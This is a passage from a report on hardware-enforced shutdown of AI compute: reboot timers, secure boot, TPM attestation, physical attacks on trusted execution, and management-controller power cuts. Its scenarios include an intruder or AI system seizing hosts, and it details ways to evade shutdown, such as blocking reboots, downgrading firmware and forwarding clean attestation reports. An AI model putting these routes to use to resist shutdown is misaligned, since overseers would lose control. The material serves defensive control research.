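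Apple responded by putting a timer inside the phone. *Reverse Engineering iOS 18 Inactivity Reboot* (naehrdine, 2024) shows that an iPhone restarts when nobody has unlocked it for 72 hours. The researcher filmed a phone until it restarted on schedule, with its Wi-Fi connected, and then traced the timer through Apple's code. This explains why police noticed iPhones restarting in storage in 2024, which a law-enforcement document had suggested was caused by the phones signalling to one another. *Apple iOS 18 (released 9/16/2024) New Security “Inactivity Reboot” Feature* (Gamette, 2025) warned police in Idaho that a Faraday bag would not prevent the restart. Gamette added that, without special tools, they could not tell how long a phone had been locked, so they would not know how soon it would restart.

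The feature nearly meets the three requirements. Each unlock resets the timer, according to slides from a 2025 talk at the security conference TROOPERS, so unlocking the phone serves as the permission. Someone without the passcode or the owner's face normally cannot renew the permission.

The timer is also hard to tamper with, even for someone who has broken into the main operating system, because it runs in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. naehrdine infers from the design that false time signals from the internet or a mobile network probably would not affect the timer.

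The weakness is in the mechanism that restarts the phone. When the 72-hour timer runs out, the Secure Enclave notifies the kernel, which signals the phone's other software to close in an orderly way. If the phone then fails to restart, the kernel crashes it deliberately. An attacker who can run code in the kernel can block both steps. They have to break in before the 72 hours are up, but some forensic companies soon said they could arrange an extraction within 24. If an AI chip had a secure timer but relied on ordinary firmware to halt it, an attacker could look for the same weakness.

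Google has added a similar restart to Android, which also waits 72 hours. 9to5Google reported it from release notes in April 2025, and Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* lists it among the features that owners get by switching on Advanced Protection. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, started with 72 hours but later shortened its default to 18, according to a post in the forum thread *Police Freak Out at iPhones Mysteriously Rebooting Themselves, Locking Cops Out*. Other users in the thread had chosen between two and eight hours. A shorter period gives an attacker less time, but the phone also restarts more often when its owner just hasn't used it for a while.

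Such restarts can be a nuisance for an organisation with many devices. Apple's *Protecting user data in the face of attack* warns that a restarted device may lose its Wi-Fi connection, which can interrupt the service that manages it. Apple therefore leaves the feature off by default on supervised devices, which companies and schools typically use, and lets administrators turn it on. If chip makers gave data-centre operators the same choice, the operator in Case B could leave the timer off.

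## Secure boot

An operator who cannot turn off a chip's timer in the settings may try to replace the firmware that controls it. To prevent this, designers use secure boot, a start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid signature. Phones, laptops, management controllers and AI accelerators all have versions of it.

### From fixed code to main firmware

Chip makers put the first code in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory, and they fix a public key, or the hash of one, in the chip. Together, the code and the key or hash form the root of trust in secure boot. The fixed code checks the first piece of replaceable firmware, that piece checks the next, and so on until the device is running.

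Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has two layers of checks. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* quotes Nvidia's product brief for one version of the card, on which a security device authenticates the GPU's stored firmware before the GPU may start from it. The GPU then runs a chain of its own. According to Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it works as follows:

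1. As soon as the GPU has power, a small security processor inside it starts running code from read-only memory. It works independently of the host and finishes its own start-up before the host loads the GPU's driver.
2. The driver sends the security processor a message giving the location of the next program in the host's memory, along with that program's hash, its signature and a public key.
3. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the program.
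4. That program authenticates and starts the main firmware, which manages the GPU from then on.

The host supplies the public key in step 2, so an attacker could sign their own program and send the matching key, and the signature would still be valid. Chips usually prevent this by comparing the key they receive with the one fixed in the silicon. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, describes a root of trust that uses a key fused into the GPU to verify both the chip's identity and its firmware.

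A hostile host can therefore deliver the firmware, but if it changes even one character, the hash no longer matches and the GPU does not start. The GPU also does not start if the host sends no firmware, so neither tactic helps an attacker who wants to keep computing.

If one signed program in the chain starts the next without checking it, everything after that point may be unsigned. A flaw in the read-only code is worse, because the manufacturer cannot correct it in chips it has already sold. In 2018 researchers published such a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. Anyone with physical access to an affected console could run unsigned code on it, and Nintendo could fix only consoles it had not yet made. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, that if a cryptographic algorithm built into hardware becomes unsafe, owners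 have to replace the hardware.

Nvidia added these protections over several generations. Nertney dates the first to the V100, which authenticated its firmware with AES, a cipher that uses the same secret key to create and check a code. Anyone who extracts that key from the chip can forge firmware. Public-key signatures avoid this risk because the chip can check them without holding the key that creates them. The T4 added encrypted firmware, to make flaws harder to find, and the Ampere generation added an external microcontroller that checks whether firmware is still valid. Nvidia also lists countermeasures against deliberately induced faults among the additions before the H100. The H100 then brought the root of trust onto the GPU itself.

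The H100's successors seem to have kept this design. The Linux documentation describes the same chain for Blackwell, the next generation, and Nvidia (2025) lists "secure boot with root of trust" in the datasheet for a Blackwell server card. For Rubin, the 2026 platform, Nvidia advertises a trusted execution environment that spans a whole rack, which extends the protection of customers' data to many chips. It does not change what a signature check at start-up can prove.

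The host has a separate secure boot chain. Nertney explains that the motherboard stores certificates, often from Microsoft, Canonical or Red Hat, and uses them to check the program that loads the operating system. The checks continue through the kernel to the hardware drivers. A bad signature early in the process halts the machine, but a driver that fails its check may only be left out while the rest starts normally. The owner can usually add certificates or turn the checks off, whereas an H100's owner cannot add a signing key to the GPU.

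### Old firmware and stolen keys

Old firmware still has a valid signature, so an attacker could load a release that has a known flaw or that predates a shutdown feature. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in the chip and rejecting firmware with a lower one. The minimum can only go up, typically because the chip records it in fuses, which are links that it can burn but never restore.

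Suppose the minimum firmware version that secure boot accepts is 7, version 8 has a flaw that lets someone bypass a shutdown command, and version 9 fixes it. Even after the owner installs version 9, an attacker can reinstall version 8, and secure boot will accept it unless someone has raised the minimum to 9. Petrie therefore recommends that owners raise the minimum when they install firmware containing a new control, and that someone verify afterwards that they did.

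Manufacturers have reasons to hesitate before blocking downgrades. If version 9 turns out to be faulty, nobody can go back to version 8 while waiting for version 10. The fuses also run out, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. Nvidia does rule out some downgrades. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, returning from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported" for customers who use the Secure AI feature on Hopper server boards. That wording leaves open whether a fuse prevents it.

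Key revocation lets a manufacturer cancel a signing key that has been stolen. A chip can hold several public keys, so if one of the matching private keys leaks, the manufacturer can sign new firmware with another and have each chip burn a fuse that cancels the leaked key's public key. The product brief that Petrie quotes lists both rollback protection and key revocation for the H100.

Both measures depend on new information reaching the chip, and a disconnected chip receives no notice that version 9 exists or that someone has stolen a key. CNAS proposes a security module that would block a chip without valid, up-to-date firmware, forcing users to install fixes. But without outside contact, the module cannot determine which firmware is up to date. If the chip also needed an expiring permission, each permission could specify the lowest firmware version it applies to, and an operator who refused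 the update would soon run out of valid permissions.

### What a successful start proves

Secure boot guarantees only that every piece of firmware in the chain had a valid signature from the key holder when it started, and that its version was no lower than the stored minimum. This guarantee depends on the read-only code being sound, the signing key still being secret and nobody having interfered with the check. A valid signature shows that the key holder approved the code, but the code may still have flaws or do something the operator does not want.

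Secure boot is still valuable for shutdown. Suppose an accelerator's firmware contains code that checks for a valid shutdown order and stops the chip when it receives one. In the design that Petrie proposes for licences, the firmware image also contains the regulator's public key, so the manufacturer's signature covers both the key and the code. If an attacker swaps the key or deletes the check, the image no longer matches its signature and the chip will not start with it, so secure boot fails closed against this attack.

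Secure boot can only preserve what the signed firmware already does. Most of today's accelerators are fail-open, so an attacker who wants to keep an H100 running doesn't need to replace its firmware. Secure boot becomes important once the firmware contains something an attacker would want to remove, such as a licence check. It already matters in the management controller, because that controller's firmware can switch off the server's power.

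The guarantee also depends on who holds the signing key. Nvidia holds the key for the H100, and neither the operator nor a government can sign firmware for it. Petrie points out that an attacker could steal the manufacturer's key, or get an employee to plant a back door in the firmware or make a modified version of it. Firmware produced either way would pass every check.

### Failures in practice

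The best-known failures happened on ordinary computers. In March 2023 the security company ESET published an analysis of BlackLotus, malware that started before Windows on fully updated computers with secure boot switched on. It exploited a flaw in an old Microsoft start-up component. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, but computers still accepted the old component because its signature was valid and Microsoft had not revoked it. Microsoft then introduced revocations in stages, because a computer that rejects old components may also reject its owner's recovery disks.

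In January 2025, ESET disclosed that several companies' system-recovery products contained a Microsoft-signed program that loaded further code without checking its signature. This gap in the chain also put computers without those products at risk, because attackers could supply the program themselves. Microsoft revoked the vulnerable versions that month, about six months after ESET reported the problem.

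PKfail was a failure of key management. In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models used test keys at the top of their secure-boot chains. The firmware supplier AMI had marked these keys "DO NOT TRUST" and expected computer makers to replace them. The private half of one key had leaked, and anyone who had it could approve their own start-up code on machines that used that key.

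None of these cases involved an AI accelerator. The H100's boot chain is shorter than a PC's and has a single signer, so fewer programs could leave a gap. An old release that nobody has revoked would cause the same problem on both.

In September 2025, Binarly disclosed flaws in how some Supermicro server management controllers verified their firmware, including a way around a fix from earlier that year. Someone who already had administrator access to a controller could install altered firmware that passed the check. The controller could then ignore a command to cut the power and report that the power was off. The altered firmware would also remain after the host's operating system was reinstalled.

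Nvidia's mining limiter failed without anyone breaking a signature check. In February 2021 the company launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. The following month Nvidia released a test driver containing internal code that removed the limiter in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded copies. In 2022 makers of mining software announced they could bypass the limiter on later cards too.

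The limiter had to recognise a particular kind of work, which miners could disguise. Petrie considers a licence check simpler to build because it only has to turn the whole chip on or off. A licence check removes that weakness, but it would not have stopped Nvidia from releasing the wrong driver. A manufacturer that builds a shutdown feature will probably also make internal test versions without it. Each is a risk if the company signs it with the same key as its public releases.

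### After the chip has started

Secure boot checks firmware when it loads. Nertney describes hardware in the H100 that then prevents anyone from modifying the firmware until the next reset, and concludes that the GPU will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware. This is a strong protection against someone overwriting the code, but it doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in the code Nvidia signed while it runs, for instance by sending it data that makes it skip a step, because such an attack leaves the code unchanged.

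Settings are another gap in secure boot. The Linux documentation describes "knobs" on Nvidia GPUs that change how the chip behaves without a firmware update, such as its confidential-computing mode or the configuration of its links to other GPUs. The chip stores a value for each knob and applies it on later boots. If a manufacturer made a shutdown feature optional in this way, anyone with permission to change the setting could turn the feature off without invalidating any signature.

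An attacker who has taken over running firmware without changing the stored copy will normally lose control at the next reset, when the chip loads a clean version. New firmware also takes effect only after a reset, so if a manufacturer adds a shutdown feature, chips that are already running will not have it until they restart. Operators try to avoid restarts because idle accelerators are expensive, and Nvidia advertises self-testing without downtime for Rubin, which removes one more reason to restart. A hostile operator can avoid a restart by keeping the power on. Secure boot also does not stop them from blocking the shutdown command.

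### Physical faults and the RAND finding

An attacker may be able to make a chip skip steps, including the signature check, by disturbing its power or clock. Such attacks are unreliable, so the attacker has to restart the chip after each failure and try again. If one attempt in a thousand worked and each took ten seconds, success would take just under three hours on average. Repeating that on all 1,024 accelerators with one set of equipment would take about four months. A designer can lengthen these times by making the chip wait after each failed start, or by requiring several independent checks to agree. One success lasts until the next reset, so the attacker benefits if the machine rarely restarts.

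Nvidia's descriptions differ on how much physical protection the H100 offers. Its technical blog lists "physical attacks" among the threats that the chip's confidential-computing features cover. Nertney's white paper limits this protection to "basic" attacks, such as devices that listen in on the connections between chips, and puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. It also excludes a hostile host that cuts a customer's network connection or disconnects the GPU's power. The H100 has no defence against these actions, which staff carrying out a shutdown may want to take.

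Ansari quotes a RAND finding that such features do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. The finding comes from a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues on using hardware to enforce export controls, and it concerns features of the H100 that Nvidia designed for clouds where many customers share machines. Ansari says these features make circumvention somewhat harder but do not fully prevent it. The RAND researchers called for more work on keeping such controls secure while an adversary has the hardware.

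The finding concerns what the H100's designers set out to protect, and does not mean that someone has broken its secure boot. A government that relied on the H100 to resist attacks by its owner would be relying on protection Nvidia never promised. CNAS reached a similar view of commercial chips in general and estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to harden them.

### Protect, detect and recover

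The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats signature checks as one part of firmware resilience. Its 2018 guidelines on the subject, SP 800-193, have three elements: protection (allowing only authorised updates to change firmware), detection (noticing when firmware has changed anyway) and recovery (restoring a good copy). The guidelines cover both code and the critical data that firmware depends on, including settings like Nvidia's knobs.

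A management controller's protection would reject an altered firmware update. If an attacker installed one anyway, the controller's read-only code should detect the change at the next start and load a clean copy from storage the attacker could not reach. Altered firmware with a valid signature would pass both checks because it would look authorised.

NIST wrote the guidelines mainly to keep computers working after an attack, so recovery needs care in a device that is supposed to shut down. If the device automatically restores an older copy when its firmware is damaged, an attacker could damage the firmware on purpose to remove a newer control. The recovery copy therefore has to meet the same minimum version as any other. It would be safer still for an accelerator to stay off until an authorised person approved the recovery, although an ordinary fault would then cause a longer outage.

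### The two cases

In Case A, secure boot prevents the intruder on the hosts from loading altered firmware into the GPUs, but the intruder can still give the GPUs work, so the run continues. The staff then try to cut the power through the management controllers. Secure boot makes it harder for the intruder to have replaced the controllers' firmware beforehand, though the Supermicro flaws are a reason to also check the power meters.

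Secure boot helps again when the staff bring the servers back into service. A reset clears anything that was only in the chips' memory, and the GPUs and hosts check their firmware as they start. The staff still have to reinstall the hosts' software from a clean source, because the intruder may have changed the program that carries out the scheduler's stop instruction, and secure boot on a host doesn't normally check ordinary software like this.

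In Case B, the operator owns the hosts and can turn off their secure boot or add certificates, but cannot sign firmware for the GPUs. With today's H100s they don't need to, because the official firmware is fail-open. If the firmware required an expiring permission, secure boot would prevent the operator from installing a version without that requirement. To get around the requirement, they would have to find a flaw in the signed code, steal a key, load an older release that the chip still accepted, or attack the chips physically.

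The operator would also have plenty of time, because their chips would keep the firmware version, minimum allowed version and list of cancelled keys they had when the dispute began. If researchers found a flaw a month later and Nvidia fixed it within a week, the operator would learn from the publicity where to look and would not install the fix.

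## Trusted platform modules and remote attestation

Secure boot rejects firmware without a valid signature, but people outside the building cannot see which firmware a machine has accepted. A trusted platform module (TPM) can give them evidence. This security component records what a machine has started, signs reports about that record and protects keys. Most modern servers and laptops have one. The industry standard, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, reached version 185 in March 2026.

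### Measured boot

During a measured boot, each piece of start-up software hashes the next piece and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM before running that piece. The TPM records the measurement whether or not the software has been altered, and the boot continues. Many machines also use secure boot, which refuses to run altered components.

The TPM keeps the record in a small set of registers, each the size of one hash. Software cannot set a register directly, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain. It can only send the TPM a measurement, and the TPM then updates the register:

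new value = H(old value ∥ measurement)

Here H is a hash function, and ∥ means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose H joins the two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 0. The firmware's measurement is 412, and the measurement of the loader, the program that starts the operating system, is 790.

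1. The firmware's measurement gives H(0 ∥ 412), the remainder of 412, which is 24.
2. The loader's measurement gives H(24 ∥ 790), the remainder of 24,790, which is 55.

If someone alters the firmware so that its measurement becomes 413, the first step gives 25 and the second gives the remainder of 25,790, which is 85. The loader has not changed, but the register ends at 85 instead of 55. Measuring the two original components in the opposite order would give 56, so the final value also depends on the order.

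The altered firmware also measures the loader, so it could send a false measurement. If it sent 275 instead of 790, the register would end at 55 again. Such a number is easy to find for this toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256. The firmware also cannot withdraw the measurement of itself, because earlier code sent that measurement to the TPM before the firmware ran.

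Nothing measures the first code in the boot chain, so everyone has to trust it. An attacker who replaced it could send the TPM the measurements of clean software and then start different software. According to Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM*, a restart erases the measurements and begins a new record.

### Checking the record from a distance

In remote attestation, a device sends a distant party, the verifier, a signed report of what it started. With a TPM, the exchange works as follows:

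1. The verifier sends the host a new nonce, such as 60918.
2. The host passes the nonce to the TPM, which signs it together with the current register values.
3. The host returns the signed report, along with a log that lists every measurement in order.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and checks a certificate showing that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM.
5. The verifier repeats the register calculation from the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and compares each measurement with a list of approved software.

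The host could edit the log to hide the altered firmware, replacing 413 with 412. The verifier's calculation would then give 55, but the TPM would have signed 85.

The certificate in step 4 starts with the TPM's manufacturer, which can put a unique key in each TPM and certify it. That key would identify the machine to everyone who saw it, so in the scheme Microsoft describes, the TPM signs its reports with a second set of keys. A certificate authority checks the manufacturer's certificate and then certifies these keys.

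A valid report proves that some genuine TPM holds the approved values, but that TPM may be in another machine. A hostile host can forward the nonce to a clean computer and return that computer's report as its own, which security researchers call a cuckoo attack. Operators can prevent this by keeping a list of which TPM belongs to which server, as long as nobody moves the TPMs.

### Keys that depend on the record

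A TPM can also seal a key, encrypting it so that only that TPM can release it, and only while the registers hold chosen values. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, uses this to protect data on lost and stolen computers. If the machine starts normally, the values match and the TPM releases the disk's key. If a thief starts a different operating system from a USB stick, the values differ and the disk stays unreadable.

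An AI company could seal the key to its model weights in the same way. If an intruder altered a server's start-up software, the server could not load the model after its next restart.

But sealing depends only on what software the machine has started. If the operator orders a shutdown and the start-up software has not changed, the registers still match, and the TPM releases the key at the next start. A company that wants to refuse a restart has to keep the key on its own server and release it only after checking a fresh attestation report. The machine then cannot load the model without the company's agreement, and the start is fail-closed because no key arrives if someone cuts the network.

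Neither arrangement affects a job that is already running, because the host has already received the key and the accelerators hold the decrypted weights. Withholding the key at that point prevents only the next start.

Sealed keys can also lock out legitimate users, because a firmware update changes the measurements. BitLocker has a recovery key for this, which an organisation can store centrally. Anyone with the recovery key can get past the TPM, including a hostile operator who finds a copy at the site. Microsoft's consumer version of BitLocker makes lockouts less likely by measuring who signed each component instead of its exact contents. Updates then leave the measurements unchanged, but an old signed release with a known flaw may produce the same values as the fixed one.

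### Why a TPM does not stop a machine

Microsoft describes TPMs as passive: "they receive commands and return responses". A TPM ordinarily does not control the power supply or send commands to the accelerators. Even if it holds a record of an altered startup, the machine keeps running until a person or another component acts on that record.

TPMs have some parts that a shutdown mechanism could use. Microsoft's *The Trusted Platform Module* lists a secure clock and counters that only go up. In 2019 the standard also gained an optional countdown timer that an authorised party has to keep resetting. If the timer runs out, the TPM raises a signal, which a board designer can connect to the machine's reset circuit. The TPM relies on the board to carry out the reset, and someone who can rework the board may be able to cut that connection.

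Attestation doesn't work well for confirming a shutdown, because the report describes how the machine started. Windows stops measuring once the operating system has started and does not record which applications are in use. If a server started cleanly on Monday and an intruder took it over on Wednesday, a report on Friday would still show Monday's clean start. The nonce proves that the TPM signed the report on Friday, but the measurements in it date from Monday.

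Some Linux systems also measure programs as they load during normal operation. Because software can only add to a register, the record could show that the training program had started since the last restart, but not that it had stopped.

A server needs power to sign a report, so a fresh, genuine report shows that the server is on. The verifier receives no report if the server is off, but also if the server is running with its network cable unplugged or the host's software has discarded the request. A missing report is therefore a reason for staff to investigate. It does not stop the server, but staff can respond by blocking the server from the network or switching off its power.

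Attestation reports are more useful after a restart. A TPM 2.0 report includes a counter that goes up each time the machine restarts, so staff who have cut and restored the power can confirm that the server restarted. Before giving the server any work, they can also check which software it started.

An accelerator that still had power would need to sign a statement about its activity to prove that it had stopped computing. If it had a tamper-resistant meter that counted every operation, two signed readings with the same count, taken an hour apart, would show that it had done no work in between. O'Gara and colleagues propose verifiable reports of how much computing a chip has done, although they aim to check training rather than shutdowns. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use. But Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible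 through firmware interfaces, so Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed ways to meter a chip against a hostile owner. Stronger on-chip meters have no working prototypes yet.

### Separate chips, processor firmware and accelerators

A separate TPM is a small chip on the server's board with some physical protection for its secrets. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) notes that experts consider this type of TPM the most secure. The chip's weak point is its connection to the processor, which crosses the board. Researchers have listened in on that connection and obtained disk keys as the TPM released them. Requiring a PIN or other second secret makes this harder.

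Intel and AMD also provide TPMs as firmware that runs in a protected part of the processor. This costs computer makers less and leaves no exposed connection between the TPM and the processor to tap. However, a flaw in that part of the processor can expose everything the TPM holds, including keys that it would normally release only if the computer had started with the expected software.

Both kinds of TPM normally record what the host starts. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have their own attestation for their own firmware. Chugh, in a blog post on GPU confidential computing, describes three parts:

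- a measured boot inside the GPU;
- an encrypted session between the GPU and its driver, which runs in a trusted execution environment on the host's processor;
- a report signed with a private key that Nvidia burns into the GPU's fuses at manufacture.

The verifier follows the GPU's certificate back to Nvidia and asks online whether Nvidia has revoked it.

A customer who wants to check a whole server therefore needs evidence from at least two companies. In 2025 the security firm CENSUS tested this on early-access Google cloud machines with Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs, using Intel's service to check the processor and Nvidia's to check the GPU. The main steps of both checks worked as expected, but two valid reports do not by themselves prove that the processor and the GPU are in the same machine.

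Outsiders also have trouble assessing Nvidia's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) works out parts of it by examining and modifying Nvidia's software, because the official documents covered them only briefly.

Attestation from a trusted execution environment can cover more than a TPM's start-up record. According to Schneier on Security, it can include a signed statement that the processor ran the code the customer wanted. An operator cannot use this statement to confirm a shutdown, because it does not show that nothing is running.

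### Attacks with physical access

Four published attacks show how much the trustworthiness of attestation reports depends on who has physical access to the machine. Three use interposers on the server's memory. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Target | Access | Equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulTPM (2023) | Firmware TPMs in AMD processors | Two to three hours with the machine | About $200 | Everything the TPM holds |
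| WireTap (2025) | Intel servers with DDR4 | Under 45 minutes with the server | Under $1,000 | A key that signs reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | The server's memory, plus control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | A key that signs Intel reports, and secrets from protected memory |

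The cost figure for faulTPM comes from SoS-VO's *AMD TPM Exploit*. For WireTap, the cost figure comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the time figure comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

Jacob and colleagues could use their faulTPM attack to recover a sealed key regardless of the values in the TPM's registers, so the registers' record of a clean start no longer protected the key. The attack defeated BitLocker when it relied on the TPM alone. When BitLocker also required a PIN, the disk was only as secure as the PIN. An AI company could similarly split the key that decrypts its model weights between the TPM and a remote server, so that neither part is enough by itself.

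The attack has limited relevance to AI servers, because the affected processors that AMD lists are for desktops, workstations and laptops, and data-centre servers often have separate TPMs. But it shows that if the component hosting a TPM is compromised, an attacker can obtain everything in the TPM. The attacker could then presumably use its keys to sign false reports.

The memory attacks were on servers. The WireTap researchers forged attestation reports that passed Intel's verification software, and used one to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain whose members rely on such reports to trust one another. They recommended that networks stop admitting unknown machines based on a report alone. KU Leuven warns that data-centre maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

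TEE.fail extended the problem to newer machines. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from a server that Intel's system rated as trusted and fully up to date. An attacker with that key can pass off even another manufacturer's processor as one protected by Intel, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Installing every update and validating the report would not have exposed the forgery.

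### What TEE.fail means for Nvidia's reports

The researchers exploited the link between the GPU and the host, without extracting an Nvidia key or forging an Nvidia signature. They told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's scheme relies on the host's trusted execution environment as its anchor. The GPU's report does not specify which virtual machine (a software-defined computer) is using that GPU, so the verifier relies on the host's evidence for this. An attacker who can forge that evidence can therefore attach a genuine report from another GPU.

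Someone who wanted to deceive an operator about 1,024 GPUs could keep a few clean ones to answer the checks while the others ran different work. Each GPU has its own key, so the operator could make this harder by listing the certificates of all 1,024 and requiring a report from each. A report from a GPU not on the list would then fail. The operator would still learn only that the listed GPUs had power and had started approved firmware.

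### The manufacturers' replies

AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, its response to faulTPM, says that physical attacks are outside the threat model for the affected processors and that an attacker needs prolonged access to each unit. AMD thought that computers with a separate security controller could defend against the attack, and recommended that their manufacturers look into this.

Intel gave a similar answer to WireTap and Battering RAM. It had stated in 2021 that its server memory encryption did not protect against someone with physical access who alters data or replays old data. It therefore did not plan to list the attacks in the CVE catalogue, the public register of security flaws. Like AMD, Intel treated TEE.fail as out of scope.

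These limits come partly from a design choice. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier protection for personal computers was stronger but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection so that the server version could cover up to a terabyte.

Intel points to an integrity mode on its newer server processors that provides additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. In December 2025, AMD released firmware against a different physical attack, which could let someone run their own code on the security processor of its EPYC server chips, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as also outside the threat model. However, AMD declined in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to release a fix for an attack reported by a team that included Battering RAM researchers.

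TEE.fail is harder to fix. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption by updating microcode, the processor's replaceable internal instructions. In their 2026 summary of the work, they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They report that some services have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only listed processors in places they know to be safe. Intel likewise suggests that platform owners identify which machines they control, so that customers can judge how well protected those machines are.

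These measures make sense for a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider. They are much less useful for enforcing a shutdown, because they rely on the people guarding the machine being on the verifier's side. An enclosure that reacts when someone opens it could help, but this protection is separate from attestation.

### The two cases

In Case A, if the intruder or AI system took over the hosts after they had started, the hosts' TPMs still hold clean start-up records. The hostile software can request genuine reports and forward them to the staff, who will see nothing wrong. If it also changed the start-up software, the reports will look clean until the next restart, after which they should show the change.

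The staff should therefore not wait for a bad attestation report before cutting the power. Attestation is more useful when they start bringing the servers back. They can keep the key to the checkpoints on a separate server and release it to each host only after checking its report. Chugh warns against running a job first and verifying afterwards, because the machine may already have exposed what the check was meant to protect. As with secure boot, the staff still have to reinstall ordinary programs.

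In Case B, the operator can stop answering requests for reports. This reveals nothing new, because people outside already know that something is wrong. If the operator does answer, the reports are not very reliable, because the operator controls the building and can carry out every attack in the table. A location check would only confirm that a hostile operator has the machines.

Sealed keys don't help much either. An operator that trained the model has its own keys and probably unencrypted copies of the weights. Even if the keys exist only inside the TPMs, the TPMs will release them as long as the operator doesn't change the start-up software.

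The outsiders are in a better position if a state has seized a foreign company's site and the company releases the keys remotely at each start. The company can refuse to release them, and any server that loses power will then be unable to reload the model from its encrypted disk. The state would have to keep the servers running on its generators, or copy the decrypted weights from a running machine before the power failed. If it had administrator rights and the host's memory was not effectively protected, it could probably make the copy well before the fuel ran out.

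## Control over ports, management controllers and power

Hardware access control means deciding who can reach the parts of a data centre that carry or execute a shutdown command, such as debug ports, management controllers, network processors, rack doors and breakers. Signed firmware and attestation reports do not switch hardware off, so in Case A the staff have to do it through a management controller or a breaker. They will succeed only if the intruder has not taken over the same equipment.

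### Ports and doors

Chip makers build debug ports into their chips so that engineers looking for faults can pause a processor, read its memory and change the instructions it is running. An attacker who opened a server and found a working debug port on the management controller could do the same, bypassing secure boot, which checks firmware only as it loads. The tools cost from under a hundred dollars to several thousand, but someone has to visit each server.

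A manufacturer can permanently close a debug port by burning a fuse before the chip leaves the factory. Its own engineers then cannot use the port to examine faulty chips that customers return, so some manufacturers lock the port instead. The chip sends a nonce to whoever connects, and opens the port only if the reply carries a valid signature. Anyone who steals the signing key can open every port that relies on it.

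Operators can also turn off unused USB ports and set their network switches to reject any device without a recognised certificate. These measures make it harder to add a device or load code, but they don't stop someone from unplugging a cable.

Locked rack doors protect the cables. Some operators require two people to badge in before a door opens, so a technician who wants to disconnect a management controller has to recruit or deceive a colleague. The rule can also delay a shutdown if only one person is on duty at night. An operator can avoid this delay by letting one person cut the power but requiring two to restore it, change a controller's settings or disable a cut-off. Restoring power has the stricter rule because a mistaken restart may undo a shutdown that people needed, while a mistaken stop wastes computing time.

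Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not need a human decision. OpenAI could still require two people to approve a restart.

### A key in the wrong position

The Triton attack of 2017 targeted Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Each controller had a physical key switch. In the "run" position, the controller was supposed to reject new programs, while in the "program" position it accepted them from an engineer's computer on the plant's network. Staff had left the switches in the "program" position, so they gave little protection against the attack.

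Because staff had left the key in the "program" position, the intruders could load their own code onto the controllers from a computer they had already taken over, without going near the switch.

The attackers exposed themselves by accident in August 2017, when a consistency check between a controller's redundant processors failed and part of the plant shut down safely. Investigators looking for the cause found the malware, which the security company FireEye described that December. If the check had passed, the plant might have carried on without working protection for months, because a safety controller that can no longer act looks the same as one that has had no reason to act.

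Turning the key would have cost nothing and might have kept the malware out, but it would not have removed malware already in the controller. US government analysts found that once the malware was in a controller's memory, it allowed further changes whatever the key's position. This implies that the controller's firmware read the key's position and accepted or rejected changes accordingly, and that the key did not physically disconnect anything. A switch that breaks the circuit needed for writing new firmware would give stronger protection. With either kind of switch, the operator needs an alarm that sounds when someone leaves it in the position that allows changes.

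### How a management controller cuts the power

A server's main power is on only while circuits on the server board signal for it. The management controller, which runs on standby power, is connected directly to those circuits.

Staff can send the controller two kinds of power-off command. A graceful shutdown works like a short press of the power button. The operating system receives a signal, closes its programs and turns the server off, but a hostile host can ignore the signal. A forced power-off works like holding the button down. The board's circuits cut the main supply regardless of what the host's software is doing.

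In Case A, the staff should therefore use the forced version. They lose any work since the last checkpoint and any evidence about the intruder in the hosts' memory. A script can send the order to all 128 servers within seconds.

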